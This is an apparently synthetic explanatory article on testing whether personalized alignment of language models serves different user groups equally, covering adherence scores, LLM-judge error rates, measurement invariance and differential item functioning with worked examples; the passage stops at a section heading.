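# Testing whether personalized alignment works equally well across user groups

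## What an adherence score measures and why groups may not be comparable

Personalized alignment means adapting an AI model's behaviour to the preferences of the individual user. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train them to have qualities that nearly everyone wants, above all correctness and helpfulness. Personalized alignment adds what one particular person wants, such as a travel plan without jazz clubs or a recipe without peanuts. Sometimes the user states the preference, but often the model has to infer it from earlier conversations.

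An adherence score measures how often a model's responses to test requests fit the user's preferences. If a model scores 78% with one group and 70% with another group that differs in culture, dialect or values, concluding that it serves the second group worse assumes that a given score means the same thing in both. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes through tests, have studied this assumption for decades, because a gap in exam marks could also reflect either a difference between the pupils or a difference in how the exam works for them.

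### Why the test has to include a user

In most benchmarks, a researcher sends each question to the model with no earlier conversation and no information about who is asking. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, call this offline evaluation and compare it with what happens in people's own accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, in equal numbers from four groups in the United States (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), who pasted 13 prompts into their chatbots and returned the answers. The researchers also sent the same prompts to the same models offline. When a prompt asked for five companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the offline answers and 35% of the answers from users' accounts.

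The difference also appeared on questions with a single right answer. On one medical question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the answers from users' accounts included all four options, a wider spread than in the offline runs. Wang and colleagues then simulated users by placing an invented profile or a stranger's chat history before each question. Across ten simulated users, one model's MMLU score varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

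Half of the people who began the survey dropped out, and the researchers chose benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently. Chat apps also differ from a bare model in more than memory, so personalization may not explain all of the variation in answers. Varied answers don't show that users were served well either, since those who did not get Tesla as an answer may have wanted it. But the study does establish that models behave somewhat differently in actual use than in offline tests. Offline tests that don't include users also can't compare results between groups of users.

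Research on bias has a similar gap. Many audits examine how a model describes or ranks third parties, such as job applicants. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could pass every such audit and still treat its own users differently. For example, it could give one user assertive tactics for a salary negotiation and give another user hedged suggestions in reply to the same request.

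### From a user's history to a score

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) bases its evaluation on personas, invented users who each have a nationality and a long list of preferences and circumstances. One persona gets hay fever every spring. In one version of the test, the persona never says so and only asks the chatbot to polish an email that mentions frequent sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. That exchange goes into the model's history along with dozens of others on unrelated matters.

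In a new session, the user asks for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic. The request does not mention pollen, but a model that uses the history should account for it. The request and the preference that the response should respect form one probe, like a single question in an exam.

For scoring, the same underlying model also answers the picnic request without access to the history. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, receives the preference, the request and both answers. It passes the answer written with memory if that answer takes the hay fever into account in a way the other does not. The full test has 50 personas with 20 probes each, and the adherence score is the share of probes passed. When preferences had come up only in passing, as in the email, the best of 16 systems scored 42.7%, though newer models have since replaced that system.

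The scorer can be an LLM judge, a human rater, or a reward model, which developers train on preference data to give each response a number. Evaluations also differ in their criteria. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who dislikes jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. A judge makes four yes-or-no checks on whether the response violates the preference, acknowledges it, attributes a made-up preference to the user, and helps at all. The response counts as adherent if these checks find no error. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a user's past posts and a personal rubric. In one case, a PhD student who is bored with their project asks whether to tell their supervisor. The rubric lists what this student wants an answer to cover, including how to talk to the supervisor, and a judge can rate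 an answer from 0 to 2 on each point.

Scoring adherence is hard without knowing the user. Ma and colleagues gave reward models and LLM judges two competent answers, one written to follow the user's personal rubric and one written to avoid it. Without the user's profile, the best scorer picked the one that followed the rubric at most 75.94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An LLM given the rubric was right at least 97% of the time. Even with a user's full history, a scorer must judge whether a preference still holds and whether it applies to the request. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five LLM evaluators on this judgement and found their performance limited.

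Under the pass rule in the hay fever test, a response fails if it shows no discernible difference from the answer written without memory. If a user's tastes coincide with what the model recommends to everybody, the model can serve that user perfectly and still fail the probe, because there was nothing to change. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by instructing the LLM that wrote their probes to choose requests where awareness of the preference would make a noticeable difference. But the rule still rewards visible adaptation, and the model has less room to adapt visibly to a group whose tastes are close to its defaults.

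### The same service, different scores

Service quality is how well the model actually meets a user's preferences. We can't observe it directly, and the adherence score is only evidence of it. A gap in scores between two groups can come from a real difference in service quality, which psychometricians call impact, from measurement bias, which is a difference that the test itself produces, or from both. A test is invariant, or free of such bias, when people with the same true level of what it measures have the same distribution of scores whatever their group.

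Suppose that group B passes less often than group A on every probe. The model may serve B worse, or it may serve both groups equally while every probe is harder for B to pass. Passes and fails alone cannot distinguish these explanations, as *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows for tests in general. If an analyst assumes a higher level of service for B and also assumes that each probe is harder for B by a matching amount, the predicted pattern of passes and fails stays exactly the same. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. The analyst needs evidence from outside the scores, such as good reason to believe that certain probes work alike in both groups.

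*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the score to expect from a judge that makes mistakes. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good responses it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad responses it fails. The expected score is the proportion of good responses times the sensitivity, plus the proportion of bad responses times the share of them the judge mistakenly passes, which is one minus the specificity.

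Suppose a model meets the preferences of 80% of users in group A and 80% in group B. The judge passes 10% of bad responses in both groups, but it passes 95% of good responses for A and only 85% for B. The first two rows of the table show the resulting eight-point gap in scores, even though the model serves both groups equally well. In the third row, the model meets the preferences of only 70% of users in B, but the judge passes 95% of B's good responses and 38% of its bad ones. B's score is then level with A's, so the scores don't show that the model serves B worse.

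| Group | Preferences truly met | Good responses passed | Bad responses passed | Adherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 10% | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78% |
| B, equal service | 80% | 85% | 10% | 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 70% |
| B, worse service | 70% | 95% | 38% | 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.38 ≈ 78% |

With groups of equal size, the judge is right about 90% of all responses in both stories, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal that it creates a false gap in one and hides a real gap in the other. The same problem arises with medical tests, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the lesson from epidemiology that differences between groups in a test's errors distort a comparison, whatever the test's overall accuracy. Published checks of judges mostly report overall figures. In *AlpsBench*, a benchmark built from 2,500 real conversations, Xiao,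 Yu and colleagues (2026) found that their judge matched human experts on 83% of responses in the task that tests the use of personal information. In the hay fever evaluation, a human check of 100 such judgements gave an agreement of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good result for the judge as a whole, but only two of the 50 personas come from Latin America. A random sample of 100 judgements would include about four for those two personas, far too few to tell whether the judge is stricter with them.

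Even a small difference in the judge's strictness between groups can reverse a comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example with two versions of a system, where the same arithmetic applies. The new version is truly better by 2 percentage points, but if the judge is 3 points less sensitive to its good outputs, it appears to be a quarter of a point worse. Adding probes would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

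Lee and colleagues use human labels to measure the judge's error rates, then invert the formula to recover the true rate. This requires labels from each group separately. In the first story, correcting each group's score with the judge's error rates for that group gives the correct figure of 80% for both. Using the judge's average sensitivity of 90% for both groups instead gives 85% for A and 75% for B, which widens the false gap from eight points to ten.

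### Five premises between the score and the service

The judge is only one possible source of error in this inference. Five premises are needed to conclude from group B's lower scores that the model serves group B worse.

1. The score reflects the same quality in both groups. It would not if, for example, a pass meant "fits the user" in one group and "differs visibly from the default answer" in the other.

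2. Each probe is equally hard for equally well-served users. Take two vegetarians who both ask for dinner ideas. If nearly every dish in one user's cuisine is vegetarian, almost any answer will pass for that user, however little attention the model pays to the preference.

3. The scorer is equally strict with both groups. This is the premise that fails in the worked example.

4. The group label picks out the people it names. Feng and colleagues sampled their personas by region, excluded any whose short description contained Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or Hebrew characters, and had all newly generated conversations written in English. A score for "East Asia" from this test would rest on two invented users who write in English. Names are an uncertain guide too, since one name can signal several things: Abeliuk and colleagues note that María Quispe suggests both an ethnicity and a social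 status.

5. The record of what users want is equally accurate in both groups, and comparable between them. Xiao and colleagues found that every model they tested recovered directly stated information about users more often than implied information. If one group tends to hint where another states, an automatically compiled record will miss more of what the first group wants. Asking people does not remove the difficulty. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalized research assistants with real users, warns that users' edits also reflect what they think the system can do. One participant held back complex requests until the system seemed to grasp the basics.

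If a premise fails, the scores no longer support the conclusion that the model serves group B worse. B may still be worse off, perhaps by more than the scores suggest.

Inferring equal service from equal scores requires the same five premises. Each can fail in either direction, and a failure that favours B can hide a real disadvantage. A lenient scorer does this in the table's third row. Easier probes for B would do the same, as would a record that lists only B's least demanding preferences. This inference may be riskier in practice than the one from unequal scores, because people tend to stop investigating when they find no gap.

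The premises only need to hold approximately. Suppose an audit of the judge finds that its pass rates for good responses and for bad responses each differ by at most 2 points between the groups. If the model truly served both groups at 80%, the judge could create a gap of at most 2 points (0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 2). An observed gap of 8 points would be too large for the judge alone to explain, so we would suspect a failure in the other four premises or a real difference in how well the model serves the groups.

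## Measurement invariance: the definition, its levels and what each permits

The first of the five premises, that the score reflects the same quality in both groups, is a matter of measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition and credits it to Gideon Mellenbergh. Let X stand for the observed scores, W for the quantity behind them and V for group membership. The scores are invariant if

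F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for every combination of x, w and v that can occur. F is the distribution of scores, and the vertical bar means "given". For personalized alignment, w is service quality. Among users whom the model serves equally well, knowing a user's group should tell us nothing more about the scores that user will get.

The definition covers the whole distribution, not just the average. Suppose equally well-served users give an average rating of 4 out of 5 in both groups, but group A's ratings lie between 3.5 and 4.5 while group B's range from 3 to 5. If a developer investigates every rating below 3.5, all the cases will come from group B.

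Whether a test is invariant also depends on how we define the groups. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not once we divide each sex by age.

### Intercepts and loadings

Nobody can check the definition directly, because service quality is unobserved. Analysts therefore assume a model of how it produces the scores. Suppose users rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 on five aspects: whether the answers respect their constraints, suit their tastes, strike the right tone, go into the right amount of detail and fit their circumstances. The factor model describes each rating as

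rating = intercept + loading × level + error

The level is the quality of service this user gets. The intercept is the expected rating when the level is zero, and the loading is how many points the rating rises for each one-unit rise in the level. The error is everything else that affects the rating, such as a slip of the finger or an opinion about tone unrelated to service in general.

The level has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst sets its mean to zero and its standard deviation to one in some reference group. With this scale, and if the errors are unrelated, the covariance between the ratings of two aspects is the product of their loadings, so the loadings can be calculated from the covariances. If the covariance is 0.8 between constraints and tastes, 0.5 between constraints and tone, and 0.4 between tastes and tone, the squared loading of constraints is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1, so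 its loading is 1.

Differences in intercepts and in loadings distort comparisons in different ways. Suppose the intercept for tone is 0.5 lower in group B, perhaps because the translated question sounds harsher, and the other four aspects have the same intercepts and loadings in both groups. If both groups get equally good service, B's mean over the five aspects is still 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 lower.

Now suppose the intercepts are equal but an aspect has a loading of 1.0 in A and 0.6 in B. An update that improves service by one unit for everyone raises A's rating by 1.0 and B's by 0.6, so the same improvement looks 40% smaller in B. The false gap also changes with the level. B's rating is 0.4 lower than A's at level 1 and 0.4 higher at level −1, so a good model would seem to favour A and a poor one B, although both treat the groups equally.

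### The four levels

Each level of invariance adds one equality to those required by the levels before it. The first three rows of the table follow the review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), and the last follows Meredith.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which aspects measure which quality | No numerical comparison |
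| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how the quality relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing group averages |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Treating people at the same level alike when a decision depends on their scores |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, ratings of tone rise and fall with ratings of the other four aspects in group A but are unrelated to them in group B. Tone ratings would then not measure service in group B.

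With metric invariance, an analyst could ask whether longer chat histories are associated with better service to the same degree in both groups. The comparison still assumes that chat history affects the ratings only through service. If long histories also made people in B stricter specifically about tone, equal loadings would not reveal that effect.

Scalar invariance permits comparing average levels across groups, which is the comparison most audits are meant to make. A group's average rating on an aspect is the intercept plus the loading times the group's average level. If intercepts and loadings are equal across groups, only a difference in the average level can make the average ratings differ.

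Many researchers stop at scalar invariance, but Meredith considers strict invariance essential for practical uses such as hiring. If one group's scores contain more error, equally qualified applicants from the two groups have different chances of meeting the cutoff. The same applies to adherence scores, because most of them count passes. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that the common belief that scalar invariance is enough is only partly true for pass-or-fail items and other items with a few ordered categories.

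To see why, suppose a response passes when an underlying rating exceeds a pass mark, and users in both groups receive a level of service that puts their expected rating half a point above that mark. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in A and 1 in B, about 84% of A's responses pass and 69% of B's. The intercepts, loadings and service are the same in both groups, so the 15 percentage point gap comes entirely from noisier ratings in B.

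Comparing individual users takes more than any of the four levels. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, considers two people from different groups who have the same total score. Since a score is partly error, the best estimate of someone's level lies somewhere between their own score and their group's average. If the group averages differ, so do the best estimates. Under scalar invariance, the expected level of the person from B minus that of the person from A is

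κ(1 − ω_B) + (ω_B − ω_A)C

Here κ is B's average level relative to A's, ω is the share of the variance in a group's scores that comes from the level, and C is how far the shared score is from A's average, converted to the level's scale. Suppose B's average is half a standard deviation lower and ω is 0.8 in both groups. The expected level of the user from B is then 0.1 standard deviations lower than that of the user from A with the same score. The discrepancy is small when scores are reliable, but a score built from three or four probes per user may not be reliable.

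### Testing for invariance

To test the levels, an analyst fits a series of models to the data from all groups. The configural model lets every group have its own loadings and intercepts. The metric model forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and the scalar model forces the intercepts to be equal as well. Each added restriction worsens the fit or leaves it unchanged, so the analyst has to decide how much worse the fit can get before rejecting the restriction.

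Researchers traditionally check a level with a chi-square test of the difference in fit between the models with and without its restrictions. In a large sample, this test rejects invariance over differences too small to matter, as Leitgöb and colleagues note. Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated. By the usual rule of thumb, a level holds if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01 when the analyst adds its restrictions.

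A change in the CFI is hard to translate into points on the adherence score, and it combines all items and groups into one number. With many groups, the test usually fails. Pokropek and Pokropek (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications*, call violations more the rule than the exception in cross-cultural research. The European Social Survey, for instance, covers 20 to 30 countries with an average of fewer than five questions per scale. The analyst can't tell from an overall failure which question caused it in which country. Modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if one equality were dropped, can help locate the problem, but researchers have no agreed threshold for them.

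These tests also cannot detect a bias that affects every aspect alike, because it looks the same as a real difference in service. If every loading is 1 and a judge marks B's responses 0.4 points too low on all five aspects, the scalar model still fits perfectly. The same happens whenever the shifts in the intercepts are proportional to the loadings. Passing a test of scalar invariance is therefore evidence that no single aspect stands out, but it doesn't show that the scorer is equally strict with both groups.

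### Partial invariance

If only some items fail, the analyst can assume partial invariance, giving those items separate loadings or intercepts in each group and keeping the rest equal. The items kept equal put the groups on a common scale, and the groups' average levels are comparable if those items do work the same way in each group.

*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can change. It analysed a survey of 2,617 users of the dating app Fledge.Love, of whom 2,385 filled in a Russian form and 232 an English one. Four of the seven questions measured how willing users were to let an AI agent chat with their matches for them, and the other three measured how willing they were to deal with someone else's agent.

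Testing each question separately showed that two, both about other people's agents, worked differently across the languages. One was about how respondents would feel if someone's agent replied to them, and the other was about two agents chatting to find common interests before the humans join. Among people equally willing to deal with agents, those using the English form more often chose flat rejections such as "weird – only want a real person".

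When Leshchikova and colleagues constrained all seven questions to work the same way in both language groups, the groups seemed about equally willing to deal with other people's agents, with an estimated difference of 0.07 standard deviations (interval −0.09 to 0.22). When they let the two failing questions work differently in each group, the English-form group's estimated average willingness was 0.20 standard deviations higher than the Russian-form group's. The English-form group also chose the rejection options more readily, which had offset its greater willingness in the first estimate and would have hidden the difference in a sum of the raw answers.

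The figure of 0.20 is fragile, however, because with two of the three questions freed, only the one about a group chat of humans and agents connects the two languages on this scale. If that question also works differently, the estimate is wrong. The English-form respondents were few and chose that form themselves, and Leshchikova and colleagues say they cannot separate a difference in norms from an effect of translation. These problems hardly affected the survey's main result, that it takes more willingness to engage with someone else's agent than to send one's own. The distance between the two was 0.71 standard deviations before the change and 0.69 after.

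### The alignment method for many groups

Deciding by hand which items to free becomes unmanageable with thirty countries. The psychometricians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed an automatic procedure called the alignment method. The name refers to lining up the scales of different groups, not to AI alignment.

As Pokropek and Pokropek describe it, the method first fits a separate model in each group, with the level's mean set to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. It then searches for the means and standard deviations that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. Suppose an aspect has a loading of 1.0 and an intercept of 3.0 in the reference group, and a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 3.4 in group B's separate model. If B's level really has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the loading becomes 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.0 and the intercept becomes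 3.4 − 1.0 × 0.4 = 3.0. The aspect then works identically in both groups, and B's service is 0.4 units better on average.

No choice of means and standard deviations will make every item match, so the method minimizes the total penalty for mismatches. For a difference x between two groups, the penalty is the fourth root of x² + ε, where ε is a tiny constant such as 0.0001. This is close to the square root of the size of the difference, so one mismatch of 0.4 adds less to the total than four mismatches of 0.1. Minimizing the total therefore tends to produce solutions in which most items agree closely and a few disagree a lot.

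That is sensible if most items work alike across groups. If every item works slightly differently, the method will still favour a solution in which a few items account for the differences. In the simulations that Pokropek and Pokropek review, it was good at detecting differences in item thresholds, the equivalent of intercepts for pass-or-fail items, and worse at detecting differences in loadings. It could also flag the wrong items when the groups' true averages differed, which is a problem for an audit meant to find out whether they differ.

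### Who takes the test when an AI is evaluated

An AI evaluation has at least three possible test-takers, whereas in an exam the test-taker is obvious. The choice among them determines what we can learn from an invariance test.

One option is to treat each user, paired with the model that serves them, as a test-taker. Each user contributes a row of ratings or passes, and the analysis shows whether a given score represents the same quality of service in each user group. This design is the one relevant to premise one, and it needs many users from every group.

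Another option is to treat models as the test-takers and give them two versions of a test, such as the same probes in English and in Hindi. The analysis then shows whether equally capable models get equal scores on both versions, which can reveal that translation made some probes harder. Because the data need not include any Hindi speaker's preferences, the analysis cannot show whether Hindi speakers get what they want.

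This design also needs many models, because each one supplies a single row. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of these descend from a handful of pretrained ones, so the data are closer to a few large clusters than to 4,500 independent observations.

Some researchers instead treat a single model as a population and sample its answers repeatedly. Sühr and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the same 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. They had to drop 18 items whose answers never varied, because a factor model can only explain variation. The statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a human sample, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance in the model's answers to that statement and 36% in people's.

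In earlier experiments, reported in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues varied the models' answers by assigning them different personas. None of the three models reproduced the five separate traits found in people's answers to the questionnaire, so even configural invariance failed. Newer models may do better, but the random variation in one model's answers, or the variation between its personas, need not have the same structure as the differences between people.

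We can also treat a model's response as the test-taker. The items are then the points of a rubric or the verdicts of several judges, and responses are grouped by who made the request. This design shows whether a scorer gives equal marks to equally good responses, provided there is independent evidence that they are equally good. Even if the scorer is fair, the model may write worse responses for group B.

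### Whether comparison requires invariance

Sühr and colleagues (2026) call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. They argue that if a test does not work equally well in two groups, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures differs between the groups. They mainly criticize giving human tests to AI models, but the claim is general, and many textbooks on human testing support it.

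Some psychometricians reject the rule that comparing group means requires scalar invariance. Scalar invariance means that, after allowing for the loadings, the gap between two groups is the same on every item. But a gap that varies across items can still be averaged, just as a medical trial can report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. An audit can likewise report the average gap over five aspects of service.

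They also argue that when the gaps do vary, we can't tell from the data which items to trust. In the earlier example, B's ratings match A's on four aspects and are 0.5 lower on tone. Suppose all the loadings are 1. An analyst who relies on partial invariance will conclude that service is equal and the tone question is biased. An analyst who weights all five aspects equally will conclude that B's service is 0.1 worse, with four aspects 0.1 above what that level predicts and one 0.4 below. Both conclusions fit the average ratings exactly. The alignment method would lead to the first, but only because its penalty favours a few large exceptions.

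This seems right, but an item that behaves differently across groups may be measuring a real failure. Freeing the tone item makes sense if the translation is clumsy. But if the item is respect for constraints, and the model ignores the dietary rules of B's members more often, freeing it removes part of the bad service from the comparison. An analyst has to read the responses to know which is happening.

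*Against the mainstream*, written in a dispute over surveys of values, gives another reason not to treat a failed test as proof of bias. It argues that when a scale has fixed end points, real differences in group averages can make invariance fail through arithmetic alone. Suppose nearly everyone in A is so well served that they give the top rating of 5. Better service can't raise a 5, so the ratings hardly vary and the estimated loadings shrink, even if A's members use the scale just as B's do. The test would then fail because of the real gap in service. This doesn't make the raw averages trustworthy, though, since the ceiling also hides part of the gap.

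Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of composite scores. How much invariance we need seems to depend on the conclusion we want to draw. We need none to say that B's average on this particular checklist is lower, but to say that the model serves B worse, we need either invariance or a reason to count the uneven gaps as part of service.

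The choice of method often won't change the conclusion. If B is behind by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 on the five aspects, the average gap is 0.6 with all of them and 0.5 without the last. B is behind whichever aspects we drop, although the cause could still be a scorer who is too strict with B on every aspect. Full invariance would be too much to require. Meredith describes the levels as useful idealizations that nobody can finally establish in practice.

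Invariance is not sufficient either. The hay fever test's pass rule could satisfy all four levels and still understate how well the model serves people whose tastes match its defaults.

A different objection applies when language models answer the questionnaire instead of people. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, study models that play human personas and call invariance tests of such data "both trivial and irrelevant". Questionnaires often fail these tests even between human populations, so a simulation that is still far from human will fail too, and the failure won't show whether the simulation is improving. They prefer to track how closely the simulated personalities follow known human patterns, such as how traits change with age.

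The objection is to using invariance to grade the quality of a simulation, and it doesn't apply to ratings from real users. Anyone who tracks progress by personality scores still needs invariance, because a rise towards the human average only counts as progress if the score means the same thing for early and late models. The objection also suggests that, when personalized alignment is evaluated with simulated users, ratings from two simulated groups may be invariant only because one language model wrote both sets. Real members of those groups might use the scale quite differently.

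## Differential item functioning: finding the probes that behave differently

Premise two is that each probe is equally hard for equally well-served users. A probe violates this premise, and shows differential item functioning (DIF), when members of one group pass it more often than members of the other who get the same level of service. The dinner request from two vegetarians with different cuisines is an example.

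A difference in pass rates is not enough to show DIF. Suppose well-served users pass some probe 90% of the time and poorly served users 60%, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 300 well-served users and 100 poorly served ones, and group B has the reverse. A then passes 82.5% of the time and B 67.5%. The gap of 15 percentage points is all impact, because the probe works identically in both groups. To find DIF, the analyst has to compare users who are equally well served. *DIF Detection and Description*, a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), describes this as the need to "compare the comparable".

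Even a large gap can occur without detectable DIF. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get a model to do something harmful. Models available only through a developer's service had a mean safety score of 0.776, while models with downloadable weights had 0.507. After matching models on their overall tendency to refuse, they found no prompt on which the two kinds of model clearly differed. With only 81 models, they could have missed small differences.

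### How IRT describes a probe

Item response theory (IRT) predicts each pass or fail from the user's level and the properties of the probe. The three standard models differ in how many properties they include:

- One-parameter (1PL, or Rasch) model: P(pass) = σ(θ − b)
- Two-parameter (2PL) model: P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))
- Three-parameter (3PL) model: P(pass) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the level, here service quality. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. The difficulty b is the level at which a user passes half the time under the first two models. Levels and difficulties are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. In the one-parameter model, a user one logit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time.

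The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with the level. With a = 2, the same user passes 88% of the time. The parameter c is the chance of passing at the lowest levels. It represents lucky guesses in an exam and, in an adherence test, generic answers that happen to fit the user. The dinner probe would therefore have a much higher c in the mostly vegetarian cuisine.

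DIF is uniform if the probe is harder for one group by the same amount at every level, so that only the difficulty b differs. It is non-uniform if the size or direction of the difference depends on the level, as when the discrimination a differs. For example, a probe might have a difficulty of zero in both groups but a discrimination of 1 in A and 0.5 in B. Among well-served users one logit above the difficulty, the probe favours A, whose users pass 73% of the time compared with 62% for B's. Among poorly served users one logit below it, the probe favours B, whose users pass 38% of the time compared with 27% for A's.

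### A Mantel–Haenszel test on one probe

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure began in medical statistics as a way to compare groups of patients across several tables. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test items. The procedure doesn't require fitting an IRT model.

To test one probe, the analyst counts how many of the other probes each user passed and puts users with similar counts in the same stratum. Suppose there are two strata, each with 200 users per group.

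| Stratum | Group | Passes | Fails | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Low | B | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| High | A | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| High | B | 160 | 40 | 80% |

In the low stratum, the odds of passing are 120/80 = 1.5 for A and 80/120 = 0.67 for B, so A's odds are 2.25 times B's. In the high stratum they are 9 and 4, which again gives 2.25. To combine the strata, the analyst multiplies A's passes by B's fails in each stratum, divides by the number of users in the stratum and adds up the results. The same sum with A's fails and B's passes goes underneath:

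(120 × 120 / 400 + 180 × 40 / 400) / (80 × 80 / 400 + 20 × 160 / 400) = 54 / 24 = 2.25

This is the common odds ratio, and it would be 1 without DIF. To check whether chance could explain the departure from 1, the analyst compares A's 300 passes with the 270 expected if group made no difference within a stratum. The resulting chi-square statistic is about 23, far above the usual cut-off of 3.84.

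ETS converts the odds ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −1.9 here. The negative value means the probe is harder for B. Under the ETS guidelines, which *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applies to a physics test, DIF is negligible if the absolute value is below 1, moderate if it is between 1 and 1.5, and large if it is 1.5 or more. This probe shows large DIF. Across all 400 users in each group, A passes 75% of the time and B 60%. This is the same 15-point gap as in the earlier example, where the probe worked identically in both groups.

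The result depends on how well users are matched. With only two strata, if A's users are better served on average, they will probably also be better served within the low stratum, which can make a fair probe look biased. Finer strata reduce this problem but don't always remove it. Holland and Thayer showed that, under the Rasch model, a fair item passes the test when the matching score is the total including the item itself. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, found that this guarantee does not extend to items in general. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the analyst matches on the other probes, as in the example. A small odds ratio is therefore weak evidence of DIF when the groups differ a lot in how well they are served.

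### Logistic regression and tests based on IRT

Mantel–Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF completely. If equal numbers of users sit one logit above and one logit below the difficulty of the probe with unequal discriminations, the two odds ratios cancel and the common odds ratio is exactly 1. Logistic regression avoids this by modelling the log odds of a pass as

β0 + β1R + β2G + β3(R × G)

R is the number of other probes the user passed, and G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The analyst first fits the model with R alone, then adds G, then adds the product of R and G. If adding G improves the fit by more than chance would, the probe has uniform DIF. If adding the product does so, the DIF is non-uniform. With R coded as 0 for the low stratum and 1 for the high one, the worked example gives β2 = −0.81 and β3 = 0. Since e^−0.81 is 0.44, or 1/2.25, this agrees with the Mantel–Haenszel result.

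The two methods can still give different answers about whether the DIF is large enough to matter. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) flags an item in logistic regression only if group membership also improves McFadden's R², a measure of fit, by at least 0.035. In the worked example, the improvement is about 0.024, so the probe would not be flagged even though its DIF is large by the other method's convention. An auditor should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results.

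Zeinfeld and colleagues used both methods to compare students with chatbots on 22 chemistry questions and 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam. Six chatbots answered 20 times each, and the newest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 46 of the 62 questions, and logistic regression flagged 20. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times, which should remove any DIF. Mantel–Haenszel still flagged many questions once or twice, and a few in 8–10% of the runs. Logistic regression flagged no entrance exam questions, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of the runs. Students' answers to those three were almost unrelated to how well they did on the rest of the test.

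For all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the published tables give opposite answers about whether students or chatbots found the question harder. One table seems to have a reversed sign. On one chemistry question, 92% of students and 48% of chatbots were right, but only the logistic regression table lists it as harder for chatbots. The false-alarm check used samples of students, but 20 runs of one chatbot resemble each other more than 20 students do, so the check can't measure how often this resemblance produces false flags.

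Tests based on IRT estimate the level and the probes' properties together. In a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits one model in which the probe has the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups and another in which they can differ. Twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution if there is no DIF. A Wald test needs only the second model. The analyst estimates the difficulty in each group, places the estimates on a common scale and compares the difference with its standard error. If the difficulty is 0.2 logits in A and 1.0 in B, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.20, the difference is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.25. The difference is therefore 3.2 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Both tests can also check for differences in discrimination, but they depend on the IRT model fitting the data.

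### DIF that cancels in the total

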